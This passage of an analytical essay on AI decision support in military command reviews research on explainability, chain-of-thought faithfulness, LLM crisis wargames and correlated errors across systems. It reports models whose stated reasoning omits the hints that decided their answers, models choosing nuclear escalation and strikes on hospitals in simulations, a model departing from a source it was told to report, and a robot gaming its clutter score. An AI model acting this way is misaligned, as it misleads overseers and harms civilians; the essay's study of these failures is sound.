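Some military work, such as keeping helicopters and drones apart or routing supply convoys, closely resembles air traffic control. The MUFASA result probably applies there, and officers would be quicker to approve routes they would have chosen themselves. The findings on inconsistency probably apply even more widely. Controllers vary their solutions even to a conflict they meet four times in an afternoon, so a staff that plans a river crossing once in several years is unlikely to have a stable method for a machine to copy. Staffs also work in shifts. Westin et al. note that controllers who take over from a colleague need to understand what that colleague was doing, which is harder if everyone's software works differently.

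Combat differs from air traffic control and treating casualties mainly because the enemy tries to cause errors, whereas pilots and patients generally do not. The figure of 50 shared errors in 1,000 applies only if mistakes happen by accident, but an enemy who builds dummy rocket launchers will make them look the way officers expect launchers to look. A program that relies on the same cues as the officers will be fooled along with them, so shared errors will be more frequent where the enemy has tried to deceive them. If the program uses other evidence, such as whether supply lorries ever visit the launchers, the enemy has to fake that as well. Such a program may have its own weaknesses for the enemy to exploit, but the officers then have a chance of noticing its errors.

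Matching a program's values to the commander's does not remove this problem. The In the Moment studies did not test deception, because they gave people and programs the same unfalsified description of the patients. At the river crossing, a program could weigh casualties against time exactly as the commander would and still recommend the Mill because the enemy had hidden half the guns on the ridge.

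## Opaque reasoning and the explanations machines give

A staff that suspects the enemy has hidden guns on the ridge will want to know how much the program's recommendation of the Mill depends on the number of guns it counted on the ridge. If the program is opaque, the staff cannot find this out by following its reasoning, and their other options depend on why it is opaque.

### Secrecy, size and unfamiliar features

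Some programs are opaque because of secrecy. A company may refuse to show its code or training data, and an army may classify both. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put the same nuclear-policy questions to eight language models and got different answers. They could not say what caused the differences, because the developers do not disclose how they trained the models. An army can overcome a company's secrecy by demanding access when it buys the software, but it may still find what it sees hard to follow.

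Other programs are too big for a person to work through in the time available. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) distinguishes this practical limit, where a person could in principle work through the code, from genuine barriers to understanding. More time would overcome the practical limit. If an officer needs ten seconds to read a rule, reading 10,000 rules takes about 28 hours, which is too long if the target will move within the hour. If only 40 of those rules affected this target and the software lists them, the officer needs less than seven minutes.

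The real barrier comes from features a model has learned that match no human concept. A large network may carry out ten billion multiplications to produce one answer. A person doing one a second would take more than 300 years to repeat them and would still not know the reason for the answer. Even with enough time and access to the model, somebody has to translate its features into terms that people understand.

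Researchers have built tools for this, with mixed success. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three that read a model's internal numbers. One answers questions about the numbers, one describes them in prose, and one breaks them down into labelled features. The researchers showed an AI agent a conversation with a model and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would change what the model did. Agents with a tool predicted no better than agents that had only read the conversation. The tools usually detected both what the researchers had changed and the behaviour it affected, but rarely connected them. When a change did alter behaviour, the prose descriptions stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases. However, the main tests used fairly small models, and in earlier studies the same kinds of tools had helped to find behaviour that researchers had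 deliberately planted.

Running a model can be more useful than reading its internal numbers. Karvonen and colleagues describe how Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of computer code whose two inputs were named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 attempts, the model said the code would produce random numbers from 2 to 9, when the real range was 2 to 11. When the investigators renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. This showed, without anyone having to look inside the model, that it had relied on the names instead of doing the arithmetic.

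### Readable models and maps of what mattered

An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the output, and plausible if it sounds right to the reader. Any kind of explanation, even the simplest, can have one of these qualities without the other.

The safest course is to use a model that people can read, such as one that works out in logical steps whether a unit has enough fuel to reach its target. As with any hand-written rules, a printout of the steps is a faithful explanation because those steps are the calculation. But according to the Modern War Institute article by Hawkins and his colleagues, such models take a lot of work to build, and they adapt badly when the relationships between things change and not just the data.

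A readable model that stands in for an opaque one can mislead its users. Developers sometimes fit a short list of rules to a network's answers and show users the rules. If the rules match the network on 950 of 1,000 past targets, then for the other 50 they explain an answer the network did not give. Even when the answers match, the rules and the network may rely on different features. The rules might classify a vehicle as a rocket launcher because of its length, while the network relies on the tracks it leaves in the mud. An enemy who swept away the tracks would then fool the network, and an officer who had read the rules would not see why.

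Another approach is to leave the network unchanged and work out afterwards which inputs affected its output. One method is to cover part of an image and measure how the network's score changes. Suppose a network gives a picture a 92% score for containing a rocket launcher. If covering the launch tube makes no difference but covering a row of trees cuts the score to 35%, the network was relying on the trees. The method fails when one clue can replace another. If the network can recognize the launcher from either the tube or the cab, covering just one leaves the score at about 90%, so both look unimportant. Only covering them together would show that the network needs one of them.

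Other methods use the network's internal numbers to calculate how important each part of the picture is, and draw the result over it as a heat map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested several of these methods by replacing what the network had learned with random numbers. A faithful map should then change completely, but some hardly changed. The methods that produced them were mostly tracing the edges of objects, which looks convincing because people look there too. Even a faithful map shows only where the network found something important, so a bright patch over the launch tube could mean that the network recognised a tube or reacted to its shadow.

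### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

Much of the early work on these methods was military, and Wood credits DARPA's projects with much of the field's growing visibility. The agency's Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, aimed to make models easier to explain without losing much accuracy, and to help users understand the models, manage them and trust them appropriately. Appropriate trust is the difficult part, because a good explanation should sometimes make people trust a system less.

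David Gunning, who first managed the programme, reviewed its results with three colleagues in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program: A Retrospective* (2021). Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough that users needed help, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. Explanations helped most when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual.

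The preference is weak evidence of faithfulness, since people may like a plausible explanation just as much as a faithful one. The last finding is more encouraging, because an explanation that helps people catch a wrong answer probably contains something true about how the system reached it. However, people in an operations room do hard tasks with very little attention to spare, so it is difficult to say whether explanations would help or hinder them.

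Wood thinks explanations are more useful to the engineers who design and repair a system than to the people who use it in combat, who mainly need to predict what it will do. That view fits a missile-defence gun, whose crew can learn when it works by practising with it, but it fits less well when a system produces a plan for a battle nobody has fought before.

### Reasons in plain English

DARPA's programme ended before language models came into wide use. Many of these models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An officer can read this text without a heat map or training in statistics. It would remove much of the opacity if it reported what produced the answer, but the model can also respond to things in its input that the text never mentions.

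*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) describes two ways such reasoning can be unfaithful. The model may choose an answer first and then construct reasons for it, or the steps may look coherent but have no real connection to the answer. At the river, a model might choose the Mill because the briefing says the general likes it, then write a sensible paragraph about the Mill's roads. Or it might list facts about the current that played no part in its choice.

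*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes a simple test for whether a model settles on an answer before it writes out its reasons. The researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and ask the model for its answer. If the model already gives its final answer after one sentence of ten, the other nine probably did not produce it. The paper acknowledges that the test has limits. Reasoning that affects the answer can still misdescribe how the model reached it, and reasons written after the model has settled on an answer may happen to be true.

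Another way to catch invented reasons is to ask a question both ways round. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and argued coherently for each. Preliminary evidence suggests that such models lean towards "yes" or "no" whatever the question, a bias that does not appear in their arguments. The rate of these contradictions was as high as 13% in one model, but only 0.37% in DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 when it reasoned at length. Models that reason before answering therefore rarely contradict themselves in this way on plain factual comparisons. A staff could try the same test on a much less clear-cut question, such as which of two river crossings is safer.

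### How often the stated reasons leave out what mattered

To measure omissions, researchers need to know what changed an answer, so they introduce the cause themselves. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions on science and other academic subjects. Each model answered every question without a hint, then again with various hints that pointed to a wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, Young counted the hint as the cause and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

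The five hints written into the prompt changed 10,276 answers. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate did not clearly rise with model size.

Young also scored the same cases by a second method, which looked for telltale words such as "professor" and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models. This gave an overall rate of 82.6%. The two methods disagree most about the hints that involve social pressure:

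| What the hint told the model | Answers changed | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the word search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's data tags contain this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
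| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but in almost half the cases Claude did not find that their reasoning depended on the professor's view. When the reasoning mentions the professor and then argues at length from the science, a reader would also be unsure which of the two decided the answer.

The two hints that models acknowledged least are the ones a staff is most likely to give by accident. An officer gives one by telling the model that the general favours the Mill, and the other by telling it that it recommended the Mill yesterday. The model may then recommend the Mill and cite the roads as its reason without mentioning the hint, and the general may take this as independent support.

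These percentages are rough. Young ran each question once without a hint and once with each hint, so some answers may have changed by chance, and an explanation needn't mention a hint that made no difference. Chance would matter most for the smallest group, the 650 cases in the first row. The wording of the hints also matters. Young found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time, whereas an earlier study by Chen and colleagues found 39% for the same model and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young's hints were more explicit, which probably explains some of the gap. A hint buried in a long intelligence summary might be more like the less explicit hints in the earlier study.

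Whether users learn that a hint influenced a model also depends on how much of its output they can see. Reasoning models usually produce a long working text and then a shorter answer, and many products show only the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched both texts for signs of the hint in 10,506 cases where it had changed the result. In 55.4% of them the working text mentioned the hint but the answer did not, and in another 11.8% neither did. An officer who saw only the answer would have missed the hint about two-thirds of the time. Access to the working text would have revealed it in most of those cases.

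*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Every explanation leaves something out, and if the roads did count in the Mill's favour, a paragraph about them is true but incomplete. The paper also points out that a model can make the opposite mistake, mentioning a hint during a final check when the hint had no influence. These are good reasons not to read the 30.3% as a rate of false explanations. But an officer checking a recommendation needs to know the deciding factor, which a true account of the other factors leaves out.

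*Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint might act as a slight bias that builds up over many sentences, which would be even harder to detect. Each sentence about the river could be accurate, but the model would mention a few more of the Mill's advantages and the Bend's drawbacks than it otherwise would. Checking the reasoning step by step would therefore find nothing wrong.

There is also no agreed way to measure improvement. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that developers can train a model to do better on one test of faithfulness, but the gains may not carry over to other tests. An army that buys a model advertised as having "faithful reasoning" should therefore ask which test the supplier used.

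Readers can sometimes miss a problem even when the model's reasoning shows it openly. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined models that were supposed to stick to a source text but replaced its claims with their own view. In 65.1% of Claude's reasoning texts, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o mostly discussed the document's structure and never mentioned the change. An intelligence analyst who wants to know exactly what an enemy broadcast claimed could get a corrected version from either model. Claude's reasoning would show the correction, but the correction would look like responsible fact-checking to anyone who did not know that the task was to report the broadcast as it was.

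### Language models in simulated crises

Even if a model's explanations were perfectly accurate, it might not decide as an experienced officer would. Researchers have studied this by running models through simulated crises, but only one of the main studies also included human players.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compares 214 national security experts with three OpenAI models in a crisis game. The experts, divided into 48 teams, advised the US president in a fictional crisis in which Chinese militia boats confront an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. The models played the same game by simulating teams of experts. Of the 21 actions available, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o chose 9, so the newest model was the least like the experts on this count. These counts include all actions for which the researchers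 found no statistically significant difference, so the real agreement may be lower.

The simulated discussions differed more obviously. The models' imaginary experts made short statements and hardly ever disagreed, even when instructed to argue, which the researchers call "farcical harmony". Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to what the team did. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing contained the president's priorities, even though these included avoiding escalation. Protecting American lives was the first priority, so this result is not absurd, but few commanders would expect it.

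Although the discussions were not a realistic account of how a team decides, they had some effect on the models' decisions. When Lamparth and colleagues had the models simulate longer discussions, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came closer to the experts' level of aggression but moved further from them in the number of actions they took.

Newer models give much better reasons. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The models wrote roughly 780,000 words of reasoning. Without being told to, they discussed credibility, reputation and the danger that each side would mistake the other's defensive moves for an attack. Payne, who studies strategy at King's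 College London, compares some of Claude's analysis to graduate-level work.

The models' choices were less familiar. Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games. The models had eight options for conceding, from a minimal concession to complete surrender, and never used any of them, even when they were losing. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a time limit, so a staff that had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it cautious.

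The reasoning did not reliably predict the action either. In one game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", then made a strategic nuclear threat on the same turn. Gemini noted that an opponent's empty threats might be hiding a real attack, predicted restraint anyway, and lost. People do this too. But Payne treats the models' written assessments as direct observations of how they reason, and the experiments with planted hints suggest caution about doing so. To find out whether an assessment influenced a decision, researchers would have to alter the assessment and see whether the decision changed.

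The 95% figure also needs care because it covers every choice above a certain point on Payne's escalation scale, including some threats as well as attacks. To represent accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one, and these replacements caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars. No people played the game, so nobody knows how often experts would have chosen nuclear options under the same rules. Payne points out that real leaders' restraint since 1945 may partly be luck.

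The models tested by Jensen and colleagues appeared far more restrained. The study asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by experts. Every model selected nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers on escalation, though the models selected nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Payne's games lasted 16 turns on average. If turns were independent, a model with an 8% chance of making a nuclear threat on each turn would make at least one in about three-quarters of 16-turn games. When a staff consults a model repeatedly during a crisis, the situation is more like one of Payne's games than a single question.

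The benchmark's more troubling result is inconsistency. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the options. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. In 24%, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something milder in others. The models had to give a short rationale each time, and the researchers found sensible references to real policy in the sample they read, such as China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. But such rationales cannot explain why the same model gave different advice on the same scenario. Only the order of the options and the randomness in how the model picks its words had changed, and an officer could not give a commander either one as a reason for the advice. Experts may be inconsistent too, as the air traffic controllers were, but this study had no human answers for comparison.

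*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) measured how often language models chose actions that the laws of war forbid. In each of 90 simulations of an air conflict, one model (GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 or LLaMA-3.1) controlled all six countries for 14 turns and chose from 30 actions. Five of these were strikes on civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp. At least one such strike occurred in 16.7% of the simulations with Gemini, about a third of those with GPT-4o and 66.7% of those with LLaMA. The average civilian harm that Drinkall assigned to strikes on civilian or dual-use targets (such as power stations) rose from 16.5 casualties in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

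Civilian strikes were a small share of what the models did. LLaMA averaged 3.47 per simulation, out of roughly 250 actions if every country used its full allowance of three a turn. But a good record elsewhere does not make up for a deliberate attack on a hospital that is serving only as a hospital. Because the models differed, a change of model like the one in Maven could also change how often the software proposes an unlawful strike. Half the listed actions were strikes of some kind, which Drinkall admits may have encouraged aggression, and again there were no human players. Drinkall had the models write down their private reasoning but analysed only their choices, so the study does not show what reasons they gave for the strikes.

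### What fluency leaves open

Language models seem to have one kind of congruence, at least on the surface, because they describe problems in categories that officers and strategists recognise. They were trained on human writing, use a staff's own vocabulary, and can discuss a plan for as long as anyone likes. This is an advance on the chess table that baffled two masters, but it may not make the older debate about congruence unnecessary.

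Whether models have the other kinds of congruence remains an open question. Experiments with planted hints show that the steps a model writes down may leave out what decided the answer, so readable reasoning does not establish congruence of process. When Ken Thompson could only say that a move was in the table, the chess masters knew they had no explanation, but a reader of a model's written steps may not notice what is missing. The solutions in Lamparth's study matched the experts' on some actions and not on others, and later models' answers differ from one model to another and often within the same model. A model that writes knowledgeably about deterrence may also set different limits on nuclear weapons or civilian deaths than a commander would. These are differences in values, and fluent writing makes them harder to notice.

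A staff with some time can test a model's stated reasons as Karvonen and colleagues did. If the model says it chose the Mill for its roads, the staff can change the briefing to say the roads are poor and run it again, perhaps ten times with each version because the answers vary. If the model picks the Mill nine times out of ten with good roads and twice with poor ones, the roads mattered. The staff can then test the general's preference the same way, by removing the sentence that mentions it. Karvonen's investigations used 5 to 15 such experiments for each behaviour and cost a dollar or two, which a headquarters planning a river crossing can easily afford. But the method finds only the influences that somebody thinks to test, and an officer with a few seconds to approve a target cannot use it.

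## The case for acting on plans that commanders cannot follow

Some military writers think commanders should stop waiting for explanations they can check. Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, argue that the best plans from advanced AI will often make no sense to the officers who receive them, and that armies need a way to act on those plans anyway. Andrew Hill is a professor at the US Army War College, and Dustin Blair is an officer at US Army Cyber Command. They want other machines to do most of the checking, rather than have commanders trust a single machine blindly.

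Their argument has three premises:

1. Advanced AI will out-plan people in some complex kinds of warfare, because it can find very faint patterns in data and try out strategies against itself without being limited by human habits.
2. The more original a plan is, the harder it will be for a commander to understand when it arrives.
3. Explanations will not help in time. A machine can offer a comforting story, as parents do about Santa Claus, and nobody in a battle can stop to find out whether it is true.

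Commanders who accept such a plan risk lives on something they cannot follow, but if they reject it, they may lose to an enemy that acts on its own machines' advice. Hill and Blair conclude that trust has to come from tested results.

The historical model for this case is Grant's Vicksburg campaign of 1863. Grant left his supply lines behind and marched through enemy territory to attack the city from the rear. Sherman thought this was reckless, but he knew Grant and followed orders, and Vicksburg fell. The campaign shows that a good plan can look bad to an expert. It is a poorer example of a plan that nobody can follow, because Sherman understood Grant's plan well enough to say what was wrong with it. One success is also little evidence of how often such plans fail.

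### What games can show

The best-known evidence for the first premise is a move in Go, a board game in which players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround more territory than their opponent. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. At move 37 of the second game it played a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge. Players learn to do this on the third or fourth line from the edge, because a higher stone usually gives up too much territory beneath it, but AlphaGo did it on the fifth. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) quotes an interview in which DeepMind's David Silver recalls that some players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one.

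In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, Simpson calls this quality "unpredictable brilliance" and expects to see it in military headquarters. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing move 37 at one in 10,000. Simpson thinks such moves come partly from a huge amount of practice and partly from the program's goal. AlphaGo would choose a 90% chance of winning narrowly over an 89% chance of winning by a lot, whereas people like to build a big lead. Silver says move 37 won the game, but Simpson notes that some observers thought the position stayed balanced for a long time afterwards.

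Go suits this kind of learning. Its rules never change, both players see the whole board, and every game produces a clear result the program can learn from. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, played itself 4.9 million times. A military program could run millions of campaigns in a simulator, but it would learn to win under the simulator's rules. If simulated drivers never get tired, its best plan may require real ones to drive for forty hours without rest. Lindsay (2023) argues more broadly that successful commercial AI relies on favourable institutional conditions that war may not provide.

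Tests don't necessarily catch this kind of mistake. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a household robot that is supposed to tidy up but is scored on how little clutter is visible. It might hide things under tables, and a test that used the same score would rate it highly.

Poker and the board game Diplomacy are somewhat closer to war, because players hide information and mislead each other. In 2017 a program called Libratus beat top poker professionals, even though they received a record each evening of every hand it had held. It sometimes bet around $10,000 to win about $100. In a version of Diplomacy without talking, Meta's program Diplodocus once abandoned its entire homeland, leaving it unable to build new units, but later recovered and finished in a strong position. These results show that machines can find original strategies without seeing everything, although the rules were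 still fixed and the score was clear.

Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player who helped develop another Meta program, has copied some of Diplodocus's habits. He suspects that its all-or-nothing opening as Germany would improve his average results, but he won't use it because he hates the idea of throwing away a game he might otherwise do well in. Dharna and colleagues explain that such programs aim for the best average and leave little margin for bad luck. A tournament player can make up for a defeat in the next game, but a commander who loses an army may not have another. Suppose a bold plan wins 70% of the time and otherwise loses the brigade, while a cautious one wins 60% of the time and otherwise ends in stalemate. A program that maximises the chance of winning will recommend the bold plan. A commander who rejects it may understand it perfectly well but be unwilling to risk the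 brigade for a better chance of winning.

### A dogfight without the usual limits

Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that hosted the final of the AlphaDogfight trials on 20 August 2020, reports that an AI from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated air combat. Aviation Week's *DARPA* reports that the pilot, call sign "Banger", was a weapons-school graduate with more than 2,000 hours in the F-16. The AI, called Falco, had trained for about five weeks on billions of simulated fights.

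Falco won largely by turning hard from the start and shooting from angles that pilots avoid. Training rules forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other or to take gunshots at angles above 135 degrees, which rules out nearly head-on shots. The simulation did not enforce these rules, and the programme's manager said both aircraft broke them routinely. But Banger, unlike Falco, had built his habits under them. He said he might not be comfortable flying where he could hit something, and that the AI would exploit this.

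Falco was therefore partly solving a different problem, in which a near-collision had no consequences. It also had perfect information about both aircraft, and it only had to keep its opponent inside a narrow cone 3,000 feet long rather than fire a gun. But Banger was spared the physical strain of the turns, because he sat in a chair wearing a virtual-reality headset.

The safety limits would not apply in war, so the trial may have exposed a real weakness in how pilots train. But people have to carry out the advice a decision support system gives. Simpson notes that Falco could make the head-on shot in the simulation and the human could not. A program that recommended Falco's tactics to a human pilot would be giving bad advice, even though those tactics won 5–0.

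DARPA's Tim Grayson said the agency had picked dogfighting because it was "a closed-world problem that an AI algorithm can learn really well". He thought machines were still a long way from managing a battle. AI has advanced a great deal since 2020, but the crisis simulations with language models did not show that the models' plans were better than experienced officers'.

### Whether people can learn what the machine knows

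People can often understand a plan that surprises them, although Hill and Blair's second premise treats surprising plans as hard to understand. Banger could describe exactly what Falco was doing to him, and he changed tactics in the fifth fight, though he still lost. In Simpson's example, a program recommends sending a tank into a town where doctrine calls for infantry. The reason might be that there are probably no enemy infantry nearby to ambush the tank, and that only a tank can cross the town in time to stop the enemy fortifying positions that would deny access to a bridge. Simpson's point is that the commander may not be able to see these assessments, and would then have only the program's general reliability to go on. But any officer can follow the reason once someone states it, and a drone could check whether enemy infantry are there.

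Go players have learned a lot from machines since 2016. In one new opening, AlphaGo invades a corner early but leaves out some of the moves textbooks recommend. DeepMind explains that this makes the corner slightly less secure but gives the opponent less influence over the rest of the board. Professionals argued about the idea, and at least one soon tried it in an official game. Silver says that top players now study AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences as standard. Dharna and colleagues cite 2023 research that found human play had improved.

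The most direct test comes from chess. Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for ideas that DeepMind's program AlphaZero used and people did not. They looked for patterns in its internal numbers that separated the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept only patterns that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero had not learned but could learn from examples, then dropped any that also fitted human games well.

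Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve chess puzzles based on these ideas. Next they saw AlphaZero's solutions, without any explanation in words. Finally they tried new puzzles based on the same ideas.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

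The four grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did the same on three and got worse on two. The paper calls this a proof of concept, since there were only four players and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have just learned to look for strange moves. And because the researchers had selected ideas that a machine could learn, the result does not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire.

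Some of the machine's superhuman ability probably cannot be taught. An earlier version of the study, *Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2023), distinguishes ability that comes from computing power from ability that comes from new knowledge or new ways of reasoning. If a plan is better only because the machine compared a billion alternatives, there may be no underlying idea for an officer to learn.

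In 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top Go player, beat the program KataGo two games to one with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. Professionals given that handicap still lose roughly nine games in ten to another leading program. KataGo was also playing with some of its handicap features turned down. In Lantz's interview in *go lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse says that in the second game KataGo chose a long, difficult corner sequence that Shin had already memorised from KataGo itself. Morse thinks Shin could look ahead at least as well as the machine. But KataGo was far better at judging which of two good positions was stronger, a judgement that comes out of a "black box". Shin could therefore learn its moves more easily than the judgement behind them.

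Studies outside these matches are also mixed on whether people can learn strategies from machines. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) finds that people can adopt machine strategies and pass them on if the strategies are learnable, easy to transmit and clearly better than the old ones. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that a language model could tutor a chess player by working out what the player already understands and introducing a superhuman idea one step at a time. But *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) tests whether people who learned a strategy on electrical circuits can use it elsewhere, and concludes that explanations written by language models are not yet good enough to help them do so.

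Hill and Blair could fairly reply that they only said original plans would be hard to understand immediately. Shin had years to study KataGo, while a commander may have an hour to study a plan. But if staffs used peacetime to regularly study the strangest plans their software produced in wargames, work out why they succeeded and teach the reasons, fewer plans would baffle them in a war.

### How fast is war?

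In another essay, Hill and Gerras explain why Hill emphasizes speed so much. They expect sensors and uncrewed weapons to require decisions faster than people can make them. Each human delay would then make the next decision more out of date.

This is plausible for shooting down missiles. But Hill and Blair are writing about operational and strategic plans, which usually take much longer. Grant's campaign lasted months, and General Caine said that the opening strikes on Iran had taken months or years to plan. A crew with five seconds to stop a missile has no time to question the software, but it also has little room for a brilliant plan. The second premise therefore fits slow decisions best, and the third fits fast ones. Both would apply if a surprise attack forced a staff to replan a campaign within the hour, and Hill and Blair's case is strongest there.

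Hill and Blair also cite a 2024 Carnegie Endowment study in which leaders in a simulated Taiwan crisis slowed down to question the logic of AI recommendations. They treat this delay as a disadvantage. It may have been one, but only if the advice was good enough to follow without questions.

### Two gates borrowed from the artillery

Hill and Blair propose replacing explanation with two automatic checks, which they call gates. In the first, calibration by consensus, several independently developed systems work on the same problem, perhaps with different algorithms or training data. If their answers match, the recommendation goes to the commander. The idea comes from artillery, where a gun does not fire until separate aiming calculations agree within a set tolerance.

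The second gate, calibration by disagreement, applies when the systems reach different answers. A person looks for the cause, which might be bad data or a hidden bias. Hill and Blair compare this to adjusting fire, in which gunners expect the first shells to miss, see where they land and correct their aim until they are confident enough to fire in earnest.

The comparison with aiming calculations is helpful but incomplete. Two gunners who work separately will catch each other's arithmetic mistakes, but if the observer gave them both the wrong location, their calculations will agree and the shells will land in the wrong place.

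Plans are also much harder to compare than aiming data. Two angles differ by a definite amount, but it is not obvious how much two campaign plans can differ and still count as agreeing. For example, AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, which a different team built, would have played another exchange first and then AlphaGo's Move 37. This is encouraging because it means that separate systems can agree on a very original idea, but a gate that compared only the next move would have recorded a disagreement. The two programs were also not fully independent, because KataGo's developers had used methods that DeepMind published.

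Adjusting fire is a weaker comparison because gunners can see where the shell lands, whereas nobody has seen the right answer when two programs disagree. The disagreement shows that at least one program is wrong, but not which one or by how much. A person has to work that out, and by Hill and Blair's own argument, that person may not understand either plan. The gate works best when a person can find the cause of the disagreement, such as an old map in one of the systems, without following the reasoning.

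### When three systems share a mistake

The first gate depends on how often the systems are wrong together. Suppose three systems each answer yes or no when asked whether a building is a military headquarters, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong in 0.1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose all three systems use the same database, and some of its entries are out of date. An entry might still list a building as a headquarters two years after the army moved out. If outdated entries cause all three systems to err in the same 8% of cases, other errors make up the small remainder of each system's 10% error rate. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases. In its last column, the third system uses recent images instead of the database.

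| | Independent errors | All three share the database | Only two share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three right | 729 | 861 | 792 |
| They disagree | 270 | 59 | 200 |
| All three wrong | 1 | 80 | 8 |
| Chance that a unanimous answer is wrong | 0.1% | 8.5% | 1.0% |

With the shared database, the gate removes little of the risk. A commander who trusted one system would be wrong 10% of the time, and waiting for all three to agree would lower that only to 8.5%. The gate would also seem to work better, because the systems would agree in 941 cases instead of 730. Different algorithms and training data would not help if every system read the same stale entry. The Pentagon's move to a single platform could make such shared errors more likely, since systems on one platform can easily end up using the same sources.

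Giving the third system its own evidence solves most of the problem, but people then have to settle 200 disagreements instead of 59. At the Iran war's average of 340 targets a day, they would have to settle about 68 disagreements a day.

Agreement between systems is better evidence when they choose from many plans than when they answer a yes-or-no question, because systems that make unrelated mistakes will rarely choose the same wrong plan out of twenty. But they can still all choose the same wrong plan if they rely on the same outdated record.

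Language models from different companies seem to share many errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions about world events. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If two systems were each wrong 10% of the time and their yes-or-no errors had a correlation of 0.77, both would be wrong in 7.9% of cases, compared with 1% if their errors were unrelated.

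The 0.77 correlation probably overstates how alike the models are. Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who knew nothing and always said 50% would have a correlation of 1. The human range comes from earlier research, so the humans and the models were not compared on the same questions. The models are also old by now, but newer and better ones may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they were accurate or came from the same developer. An army that bought the three best models might therefore get three that tend to make the same mistakes.

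Testers can measure how often three systems are all wrong on the same case, but they need many cases with known answers. To be 95% confident that this happens less than once in 1,000 cases, they would need about 3,000 cases in which it never happened. Armies may have that many cases for identifying vehicles, but they don't for planning campaigns.

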